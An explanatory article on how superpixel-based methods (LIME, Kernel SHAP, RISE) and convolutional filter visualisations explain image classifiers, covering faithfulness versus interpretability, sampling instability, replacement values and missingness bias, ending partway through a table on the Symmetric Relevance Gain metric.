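# Superpixels and convolutional filters as explanations of image classifiers: what networks use and what people see

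## Pixels, filters and what an image explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "acoustic guitar". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled examples. These networks work well but are very hard to interpret. AlexNet, a 2012 network and an early demonstration of the approach, contains about 61 million learned numbers, and Fong (2020) observes in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* that nobody can understand a model by going through that many.

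Researchers have therefore developed explanations, mostly pictures, that point to the part of the image or network behind a score. Most use either superpixels or filters. A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture, which the explanation treats as one piece of the image. A filter, also called a convolutional mask or kernel, is a small grid of learned weights that the network slides across the image or an earlier layer's output. Both give pictures that are easy to look at, but the pictures may not correspond to anything the network relies on, and people may misinterpret them.

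Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet. By August 2014 this collection held 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories, and its 1,000-category subset became the standard benchmark (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Some newer experiments use vision transformers, which cut the image into equal patches and process them as a sequence, without convolution (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*).

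### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for the red, green and blue light at each pixel. The network places a filter over one small patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a 3×3 filter on a single grid, where 0 means dark and 1 means bright:

```
filter          edge patch      uniform patch
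-1  0  1        0  0  1         1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1         1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1         1  1  1
```

On the edge patch, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows total 3. On the uniform patch, each row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the total is 0. Any other shade of grey would also give 0, since the weights in each row cancel. If the edge patch is flipped so that the bright column is on the left, the total is −3. This filter detects a vertical boundary with dark on the left and bright on the right.

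The network repeats the sum at every position. Fong works through a single row of pixels with the values 1, 6, 5, 4, 1 and the weights −1, 0, 1. The three possible positions give 4, −2 and −4, which indicate a rise in brightness followed by two falls. For a whole picture, the results form a grid called the filter's activation map, which shows how strongly the filter responds at each place. Because the weights are the same at every position, the same edge gets the same response in the corner as in the middle. Most networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with 0, so Fong's row becomes 4, 0, 0. A pooling step may then shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

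A layer holds many filters and produces one activation map for each. In the version of AlexNet that Fong diagrams, 64 filters of 11×11 pixels turn a 224×224 image into 64 maps of 55×55. After pooling, the second layer's filters slide across those maps. Each filter has a separate slice of weights for each of the 64 maps and sums the results across the maps. After five such layers and their pooling steps, 256 maps of 6×6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. Three further layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, reduce these to 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, and finally 1,000, one score per class. A final formula converts the scores into probabilities. Many explanation methods use the gradient of a score, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

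A number in a late activation map depends on far more of the photograph than a number in an early map. Its receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a rule for the field's size. If all filters move one position at a time, the field's width is 1 plus the sum of (k − 1) over the layers, where k is the width of each layer's filters. Two layers of 3×3 filters therefore cover 5 pixels, and three cover 7. If a layer's filters move s positions at a time, the contribution of every later layer is multiplied by s. By this rule, the field in AlexNet is 11 pixels wide in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second, 99 in the third and 195 after the last pooling step. In ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

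These are outer limits, and pixels near the centre of the field have more paths through which to affect the result. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, so that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. A strong value in a late feature map therefore indicates roughly where the evidence lies but is a poor guide to its outline.

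### Why only first-layer filters work as pictures

A weighted sum is large when the large weights fall on bright pixels, so, as Guerzhoy (2017) teaches in *Understanding How ConvNets See*, a first-layer unit is most active when the patch in front of it looks like its own weights. Printing the weights therefore shows what the filter responds to. A first-layer filter has three slices, for red, green and blue, so it prints as a small colour image. The original AlexNet had 96 of these filters, each 11×11. According to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), first-layer filters always include edges at various angles and, if the training images are in colour, pairs of opposing colours, whatever the architecture and the data.

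Displaying a filter's weights as an image doesn't show what the filter responds to in deeper layers. A filter in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer covers only 3×3 positions, but it covers them on 384 activation maps at once, so it has 3,456 weights, which display as 384 tiny grey squares. None of these weights applies directly to pixel brightness. A positive weight on map 17 means that the filter responds more strongly where filter 17 of the previous layer responded. Interpreting that weight requires knowing what filter 17 responds to, which depends in turn on the 192 maps beneath it, and so on down to the pixels.

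*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading a network's weights to reading a compiled computer program in which every instruction is visible but the variables have no names. It uses feature visualisations as the names. These are synthetic images optimised to make a filter respond as strongly as possible. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cautions that these images can also be hard to interpret, in which case the difficulty has only moved from the weights to the images.

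### One unit from the image, one from the network

Software can divide a photograph into superpixels without using the classifier, so the superpixels are the same whether the classifier is AlexNet or a vision transformer. According to *Is an Image Also Worth 16x16=256 Superpixels?* (Avelar, Tavares and Lamb, 2026), SLIC is widely regarded as one of the most stable superpixel algorithms. Its inputs are the colours and positions of the pixels, the number of superpixels wanted, and a constant that sets how much distance counts relative to colour. It assigns each pixel to a nearby cluster, recomputes the cluster centres, and repeats.

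This independence is deliberate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the superpixel-scoring method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted pieces that people understand "regardless of the actual features used by the model". They also noted that if a network labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", the presence or absence of any one piece does not account for the label, because the tint is everywhere. A method that works only with superpixels can still score each piece of such a picture, but a reader could study those scores for a long time without guessing that the network is responding to the tint.

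Filters have the opposite problem. A filter is certainly part of the computation, but it isn't a picture, so somebody has to make one. Guerzhoy's slides show the photographs that activate a filter most strongly. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) runs the network's operations in reverse to trace a filter's activity back to the pixels. Network Dissection, a later method, compares activation maps with objects that people have outlined by hand. Each of these methods can misrepresent a filter or capture only part of what it does. A filter can also be part of the network without mattering much for a given answer. If the later layers multiply its activation map by weights close to zero, the class score barely depends on it.

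### Three questions that people run together

A heat map is a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should test it as one. They work on language, but the point also applies to images. Researchers can ask whether the units of an explanation, such as superpixels or filters, make sense to a person, whether the network uses them, and whether the person who looks at the explanation draws the right conclusion. A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others, and treating it as strong evidence causes much confusion.

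Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what changes the network's output. If an explanation ranks the beak above the sky, then removing the beak should lower the "bird" score more than removing the sky does. Jacovi and Goldberg define the term a little more broadly, as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, and want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree. Every explanation is an approximation, so some input will always expose a gap, and simply labeling an explanation "not faithful" is therefore not very useful.

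Human interpretability is how well people shown an explanation can predict or describe what the network or filter responds to. It differs from plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how convincing people find an explanation. A person can find an explanation convincing and still guess wrong about how the network or filter will respond to the next image.

An explanation can be interpretable to people without being faithful to the network. Suppose a network sorts harbour photographs into ferries and cargo ships. Every ferry photograph in the collection came from one camera, whose sensor leaves a fixed pattern over the whole frame, too faint to see. The network has learned only this pattern, and its ferry score is a weighted sum of pixel values that is high when the pattern is present. Now suppose an explanation highlights the rows of passenger windows. People who see it predict that the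 network will label any photograph with rows of windows a ferry, and they are right for nearly every photograph in the collection. The explanation helps them predict the network's output, but it is false, because painting over the windows hardly changes the score.

A different explanation of the same network lists the weight on each of the 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 × 3). It is exactly faithful, because changing any pixel value moves the score by the listed amount. But it looks like television static, and nobody could tell from it what the network responds to.

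People who believe the network relies on the windows will predict its output correctly until someone photographs a cargo ship with the ferry camera. A test of human interpretability is therefore only as good as the images in it. The sensor pattern is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. As long as the shortcut and the real object always appear together, successful predictions can't show which one the network uses.

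Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result, even though no highlight reflects how the model reached its answer. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help either, because they would have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

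There is evidence that a network's explanations can look much better while its behaviour barely changes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then trained networks with an extra penalty that pushed the explanation towards the outline of the garment. On their measure, the penalty raised agreement with the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. To test whether the networks still relied on the shortcuts, they assigned the shortcuts at random in the test images. The penalty raised accuracy on these images by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the garment alone raised it by up to 4.8 points, mainly where cropping to the garment could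 remove the shortcut. The images are small and artificial, but the result is easy to interpret because the misleading cues were known in advance.

People can still misread an explanation that passes both tests. Suppose a better-trained ferry network does rely on the windows, and the highlighted superpixels cover them. The highlight marks their location, but does not show whether the score depends on their shape, their spacing, their colour or the contrast between glass and white paint. A viewer who concludes that the network recognises rows of rectangles may be right, or may wrongly predict how it will classify a ferry with a dark hull. To find out what people concluded, an experimenter has to ask them to predict the network's output on images they have not seen, and then check their predictions against what the network does.

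## How superpixels are scored

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores superpixels by hiding random parts of a photograph, recording how the class score changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results. This gives each superpixel a region score, a number for its influence on the prediction. LIME needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Several later methods use the same procedure with one or two steps changed.

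### LIME step by step

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the steps the LIME software performs. The software first cuts the image into d superpixels, usually several dozen. It then draws an occlusion pattern, a list of which superpixels to show and which to hide, by tossing a fair coin for each one. It replaces the pixels in each hidden superpixel, by default with the superpixel's average colour. The software makes 1,000 pictures this way and runs the network on all of them.

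Pictures that resemble the original get more weight in the fit. If a pattern keeps a share u of the superpixels, its weight is

```
weight = exp( −(1 − √u)² / (2ν²) )      with ν = 0.25
```

1 − √u is the cosine distance between the pattern and one that keeps every superpixel. The kernel width ν sets how fast the weight falls as this distance grows. A picture has a weight of 0.98 when 90% of its superpixels are visible, 0.50 when half are, and 0.02 when 10% are.

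The software then looks for the numbers β₀, β₁, ..., β_d that make the following total as small as possible:

```
Σ weight × (network output − β₀ − sum of β_j over visible superpixels)²  +  λ Σ β_j²
```

The first part measures how badly a plain sum of region scores reproduces the network's outputs. The second part, a ridge penalty with λ = 1, pulls the scores towards zero. Superpixel j has region score β_j, and the display highlights the five superpixels with the highest positive scores. The LIME package's documentation lists the same sample size, distance, kernel width and number of displayed superpixels as defaults.

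Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a slightly different method. They first picked at random how many superpixels to keep, then which ones. They also suggested straight-line (L2) distance for images, whereas the package uses cosine distance. Both differences affect how stable the scores are.

Ribeiro and colleagues' best image example is a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which the two kinds of guitar share, and they concluded that the network was not acting unreasonably. They may be right, but nobody knew independently what the network had used. In their text experiments they did know which words mattered, because they trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words, but these classifiers are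 a much easier case than Inception.

### Kernel SHAP and what Shapley values promise

LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights would give the scores certain guaranteed properties, and called the result Kernel SHAP. The superpixels, the patterns, the queries and the linear fit all stay. The ridge penalty goes, and a pattern that keeps k of the d superpixels gets the weight

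```
weight = (d − 1) / ( C(d,k) × k × (d − k) )
```

where C(d,k) is the number of different patterns that keep exactly k. With ten superpixels, a pattern that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a pattern that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. Kernel SHAP therefore leans on nearly empty pictures as heavily as on nearly complete ones, while LIME's weight falls steadily as pieces disappear.

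The formula divides by zero when k = 0 or k = d, so Kernel SHAP treats these two patterns as hard constraints (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). The constant β₀ must equal the network's output with everything hidden, and β₀ plus all the region scores must equal its output on the full picture.

If the fit covers all 2^d patterns, the region scores are exactly the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with everything hidden and uncover the superpixels one at a time in a random order. Note how much the class score changes when superpixel j appears, and average that change over all possible orders. In symbols, with S standing for any set of superpixels that leaves out j:

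```
φ_j = Σ  |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ×  [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]
       S
```

Lundberg and Lee prove that only these scores have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the network's output (local accuracy). A feature that was absent from the input gets a score of zero (missingness). If the network changes so that a superpixel contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not go down (consistency).

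The theorem applies only to explanations that assign one number to each superpixel and add the numbers together. It determines which numbers to use in such an explanation, but not whether this form suits the network. The values also depend on what the network receives in place of a hidden superpixel, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses too.

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples shows the problem. They described a sickness score to 30 people: 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. The participants had to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms for a patient with both. Their most common answer was 1 each, which matches the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee count this in favour of SHAP because they think a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model.

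But removing the fever raises the sickness score from 2 to 5, even though the fever's Shapley value is positive. The fever adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second, so its average is 1. If the patient with both symptoms scored 0 instead of 2, both Shapley values would be zero, although removing either symptom would still change the output by 5. Shapley values are a sensible way to share out credit, but they don't predict what happens when one piece is removed, which is how most people would read a heat map.

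### What LIME's scores converge to

LIME has no such list of properties, so it was unclear for some years what its numbers measure. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that with enough random patterns the scores settle on fixed values that depend only on the network, the image and the settings. (Their guarantee is loose. The number of patterns it asks for contains the factor e^(4/ν²), which at the default width is about 6 × 10²⁷.) They also derived a formula for the fixed values. It is messy in general, but for a very wide kernel, where all patterns count equally, it shrinks to

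```
β_j = 2 × ( E[f | j kept] − E[f] )
```

Here E[f] is the network's average output over all random patterns, and E[f | j kept] is its average over the patterns that keep superpixel j. Since a coin toss decides whether j stays, the score equals the average output with j visible minus the average output with j hidden. This is a reasonable measure, but it averages over pictures with about half of their superpixels missing, so it describes the intact photograph only indirectly.

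Garreau and Mardaoui test the formula on a simple network for which the right answer is obvious. The network outputs 1 if every pixel of some fixed shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape, spread over p superpixels, and hiding any of these removes the part of the shape inside it. The network then outputs 1 only when all p are visible, which happens in a fraction 1/2^p of the random patterns. Among the patterns that keep a given one of the p visible, the fraction is 1/2^(p−1), because only the other p − 1 must also be visible. The difference between the two fractions is 1/2^p, and doubling it gives a region score of 1/2^(p−1) for each of the p superpixels. All other superpixels get 0.

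| Superpixels the shape covers | LIME score of each | Sum of LIME scores | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 0.2 |

LIME highlights the right superpixels, but the size of their scores is harder to justify. Hiding any one of the five superpixels in the last row changes the output from 1 to 0, yet each has a LIME score of only 0.0625. The score also doesn't depend on how much of the shape a superpixel contains. If a single pixel of the shape falls in a neighbouring superpixel, that neighbour gets the same score as the superpixel containing the rest.

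For a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, the result holds at any kernel width. A superpixel's score is the sum, over its pixels, of the network's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement value. This is exactly how much the output drops when the superpixel is replaced, so LIME is perfectly faithful here. The imagined ferry classifier was linear, so LIME would score its superpixels correctly, but the scores would not reveal the sensor pattern.

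### Needing both and needing either

Two hypothetical networks recognise bicycles in an image where each wheel fills one superpixel. The first outputs 1 only if it finds both wheels, and the second outputs 1 if it finds at least one.

| Visible | Network that needs both | Network that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither wheel | 0 | 0 |
| Front wheel only | 0 | 1 |
| Rear wheel only | 0 | 1 |
| Both wheels | 1 | 1 |

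For the first network, the average output is 0.5 with the front wheel visible and 0 with it hidden, so the front wheel scores 0.5. For the second, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the front wheel again scores 0.5. The rear wheel also scores 0.5 for both networks, so the two heat maps are identical.

However, covering the front wheel in the photograph stops the first network from recognising the bicycle but does not change the second network's output. The map therefore does not show whether a classifier would recognise a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car.

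The quality of the fit doesn't distinguish the two networks either. For both, the best linear formula misses the true output by 0.25 on each of the four patterns, too high on some and too low on others. The formulas differ only in the constant β₀, which is −0.25 for the first network and +0.25 for the second, and LIME's picture doesn't show it. At the default kernel width the scores differ slightly, because LIME gives more weight to nearly complete pictures. On an image with 60 superpixels they are about 0.51 and 0.49, too close for a viewer to tell apart by colour.

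Shapley values don't distinguish the two networks either, because both superpixels get exactly 0.5 in each network. With p superpixels, a network that needs all of them and a network that needs any one of them get the same LIME scores in the wide-kernel limit, 1/2^(p−1) each, and the same Shapley values, 1/p each. More samples would not help, since these are the values infinitely many samples would give. Both methods lose the information when they reduce the network's behaviour to one number per superpixel.

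Real networks probably show a lot of both kinds of behaviour. A photograph usually contains several clues that are each enough to identify its label, and some clues matter only in combination.

### A second route to similar maps

Integrated gradients is another way of assigning credit, pixel by pixel. It starts from a reference image, such as a black one, and gradually blends it into the photograph. It computes the gradient of the class score at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the reference. Averaging helps because the gradient at the photograph itself can be close to zero when the network is very confident.

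The result for linear networks implies that if a network were roughly linear between the two images, LIME's score for a superpixel should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They listed the top five superpixels under each method and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share three of their five superpixels have a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43.

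| Network | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.35 |
| Chance, with 60 superpixels | 0.05 |

On small 32×32 images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. The overlap falls as networks become more complicated, but it is still far above chance for full-sized ones. Some of the remaining mismatch may be noise in LIME, which used its default 1,000 patterns.

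This overlap is not evidence that either map is right. Both methods compare the photograph with the same replacement image and give each superpixel a single number, so they can both be wrong in the same way. Garreau and Mardaoui say that they did not evaluate the summed gradients as an explanation. The gradients are faster to compute, needing 20 steps per image where LIME needed 1,000 queries. However, they give a blank map for a classifier built from decision trees, because its gradient is zero everywhere.

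### Why repeated runs disagree

Two runs of LIME on the same photograph often highlight different superpixels. The network gives the same output for the same input, so if both runs use the same superpixels, the difference comes from which ones LIME randomly hides. An image with 60 superpixels has about 10¹⁸ possible patterns of hidden and visible superpixels, and LIME tries 1,000.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured how much LIME runs disagreed for a ResNet-18 network on 100 ImageNet photographs. They kept the superpixels fixed, ran LIME with ten random seeds and compared the top 20 superpixels from each pair of runs. The average overlap was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 patterns.

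They explain that almost all the pictures have almost no weight in the fit. With 20 superpixels, hiding just one gives a picture a weight of about 10⁻⁷ in their set-up, and hiding half gives it about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty is not reduced to match, so it dominates the fit and pushes every score towards zero. Which score is highest then depends on chance in the sampling. The fitted formula accounted for almost none of the variation in the network's output.

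That diagnosis depends on the distance measure. Tan and colleagues used L2 distance, as the original LIME paper recommends for images, and kept the package's kernel width of 0.25. Under the package's default cosine distance, a half-hidden picture has a weight of 0.50, so the argument about vanishing weights does not apply. The problem affects users who follow the LIME paper's advice on distance but keep the default width.

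GLIME addresses this by drawing each pattern in proportion to its weight and counting all the draws equally, instead of drawing all patterns equally often and then discounting most of them. At a width of 0.25, the overlap between runs rises to 0.998 with 1,024 patterns.

This number is less impressive than it looks, because a method can be perfectly stable and still uninformative. By the published formula, GLIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. At σ = 0.25, it hides a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. A thousand patterns on a 60-superpixel image would then almost never hide anything, and the runs would agree because they all showed the network the same intact photograph. The overlap is 0.725 at σ = 1, where the formula hides about a quarter of the superpixels, and 0.661 at σ = 5, where it hides about half.

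A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding pieces. Its overlap is about 0.9 at every width Tan and colleagues tried, and it needs no replacement value. However, it measures how the network responds to noise rather than to the absence of a part. Ten people rated how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave GLIME 3.37 on average and LIME 2.96. These ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show which method is more faithful.

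*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) found a separate problem that does affect the default distance. Flipping a fair coin for each superpixel nearly always hides about half of them. With 50 superpixels, the chance that a pattern keeps 40 or more is about one in 84,000, so a typical run contains no picture that is close to the original. If the network can't recognise half-hidden pictures, nearly all its outputs are close to zero, and a linear fit to them gives every superpixel about the same score. In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a hyena with 99.46% confidence. LIME's map singled out part of the image when it had 50 superpixels, but became increasingly uniform as the number rose to 200.

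Rashid and colleagues fix this with stratified sampling. For each picture, the software draws a number q between 0 and 1, then keeps each superpixel with probability q. This makes every count of visible superpixels, from none to all, equally likely, which is close to what Ribeiro and colleagues originally described. To avoid biasing the fit, the software then multiplies the weight of a picture with k visible superpixels by (d + 1) × C(d,k) / 2^d.

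On 150 ImageNet photographs, the new sampling gave a wider range of network outputs, more contrast between region scores and, on average, a better linear fit. More contrast makes a map easier to read, though not necessarily more correct. The correction also undoes much of the sampling's effect. With 50 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a picture with 25 visible pieces by 5.7 and that of a picture with 40 by 0.0005, so nearly intact pictures again have little influence. Rashid and colleagues mention the alternative of giving each number of visible pieces equal weight, which would bring LIME closer to Shapley values, but did not test it.

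### What additive scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of formulas has a weakness similar to the one in the bicycle example. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

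Suppose a user looks at the attribution to guess whether the class score will rise or fall if one feature increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues grade the guess by two rates, the chance of being right when the score rises and the chance of being right when it falls, each for the network where that chance is lowest. By the theorem, the two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

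The proof changes the network's output on inputs far from the image. Suppose two networks' outputs depend only on the brightness of one patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The patch has brightness 0.6, the baseline is black, and both networks output 0 for black. Network A's output climbs steadily and passes 0.8 at brightness 0.6. Network B's output climbs to 1 at brightness 0.5, then falls, passing 0.8 at brightness 0.6. Because the patch is the only feature, completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 in both networks. Brightening the patch slightly raises A's output but lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a network that has both.

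The theorem applies only if the set of possible networks is rich enough to contain such bends, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks. The features must also vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. A superpixel is either visible or hidden, so the theorem does not strictly cover the effect of hiding it, but the bicycle and fever examples show that the scores can mislead about that effect.

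Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attributions can also fail outside the worst case. They prove that, under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time for a very simple family of curves, ax^n − x with a drawn at random. They also tested whether attributions for convolutional networks trained on image data could be used to predict which way the output would move, or whether it would move much at all. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, a smoothed version of gradients and LIME were all close to random guessing. The image experiments are weak evidence about whole superpixels, however, because they treated single pixels as features, and nudging one pixel barely affects most networks.

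*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that linear scores struggle with complicated functions, as expected, but more surprisingly also fail on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features.

Attributions are still correct if the network is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient predicts without error whether a small enough change will have an appreciable effect, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than chance. For everything else, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network repeatedly about that. To find out whether an X-ray classifier depends on a watermark, one can alter the watermark in many ways and watch the output. In the bicycle example, hiding only the front wheel shows which of the two networks one has.

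Another option is to score groups of superpixels. Besides its negative result, *Sum-of-Parts* has a positive one for this approach. Adding a term for "both wheels visible" to the formula separates the bicycle networks, because the term gets +1 for the network that needs both wheels and −1 for the network that needs only one. Finding the groups is difficult because an image with 60 superpixels has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, while a default run of LIME uses 1,000 pictures.

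## What happens when part of an image is hidden

LIME and Kernel SHAP compare pictures that show a superpixel with pictures that hide it. A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so the software hides a superpixel by filling it with a replacement value. The region score therefore measures the effect of swapping the original pixels for that value.

### How the replacement changes the score

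Common choices are black, a fixed grey, the superpixel's own average colour, a blurred copy of the region, and inpainting, in which software invents content to fit the surroundings. For a linear network, the result from Garreau and Mardaoui mentioned earlier shows how much the choice matters:

```
region score = Σ weight × (pixel − replacement)      over the superpixel's pixels
```

Suppose a superpixel has 100 pixels, all of brightness 0.8, and the pixels around it have brightness 0.3. The network's weight on each of the 100 pixels is 0.02.

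| Replacement | Brightness of the filling | Region score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.6 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The superpixel's mean colour | 0.8 | 0 |
| Blur | 0.8, lower near the edges | slightly above 0 |
| Inpainting that continues the surroundings | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| White | 1 | −0.4 |

The network and the photograph are the same in every row. When the superpixel is filled with its mean colour, which is LIME's default, it scores zero even though its brightness adds 1.6 to the network's output. This would happen with any network, linear or not, because filling a uniform superpixel with its mean colour leaves the picture unchanged.

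Nearly uniform superpixels are common. If a network recognised fire engines by their plain red panels, LIME's default map could leave the panels almost blank.

Replacing superpixels with black has the same problem in dark regions. Garreau and Mardaoui used LIME with black replacement to explain a linear model's output on a handwritten digit. The model's largest weights were towards the lower right corner, but one superpixel in that area was entirely black, so replacing it changed nothing and it scored zero.

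Another option is to fill each superpixel with several colours in turn and average the network's outputs. Wei, Chang and colleagues do this in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, using ten colours taken from the photograph. When they used random colours instead, the maps highlighted most of the sky around a vulture and much of the ground around a mousetrap. They treat this as a mistake because it is counter-intuitive, but a network could be using the sky to recognise vultures.

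### Why networks misread occluded pictures

A network learns its weights from complete photographs. LIME then runs it on pictures in which about half of the superpixels have been replaced with flat patches, and ordinary training doesn't determine how the network should respond to those. The patches also add edges of their own. A black square on a bright wall has a dark-to-bright boundary on its right side, which strongly activates the edge filter described earlier. Later layers combine such edges just as they combine the edges of real objects.

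Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the resulting errors, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They removed 16×16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs in random order, most relevant first, or least relevant first. For a ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, takes an image as a sequence of separate items called tokens, so they could drop the missing patches' tokens and run the network on the rest.

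As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With 25% of the image black, its predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph, as measured by label distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. The transformer's predictions changed much later, and the new label was usually related to the original one.

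The bias also affects LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its hidden regions were removed by dropping tokens, which requires no replacement colour.

Their next experiment is better evidence. They removed the top-scoring regions and counted how often the prediction changed. The transformer's prediction changed faster when they used its own LIME explanation than when they used explanations made for other networks, and much faster than when they used random ones. For the ResNet, all of these explanations, including the random ones, did about equally well.

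Training, as well as convolution, affects how a network responds when part of an image is hidden. Jain and colleagues altered their training images only by random cropping and flipping. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two ResNet-50 networks. The one trained with a more elaborate set of image alterations still predicted the right class confidently when constant-colour patches covered much of the picture.

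Transformers are also affected if the software blackens pixels instead of dropping tokens. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a transformer that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". Blackening irrelevant areas changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A perturbation method could then attribute the diagnosis to those areas.

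### Insertion, deletion and Symmetric Relevance Gain

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests of faithfulness together with a new kind of heatmap.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) doesn't use superpixels. It switches the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount, and dims the photograph wherever the grid is off. After N such pictures, each pixel gets the score

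```
importance = Σ (network output × visibility of the pixel) / (N × average visibility)
```

This estimates the network's average output when the pixel is visible. The wide-kernel LIME formula subtracts a constant from the same average, so the two methods would rank pieces identically if they used the same pieces and each piece had a 50% chance of being hidden.

The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, most important first, and plots the class probability against the share removed. A small area under the curve counts as good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred photograph and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a large area counts as good.

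Blücher and colleagues combine two removal orders into one number, the Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG). They remove the regions once with the most influential first and once with the least influential first, and subtract the first area from the second. In a made-up picture with four superpixels, the class probability might change like this:

| Superpixels hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
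| Least influential first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |
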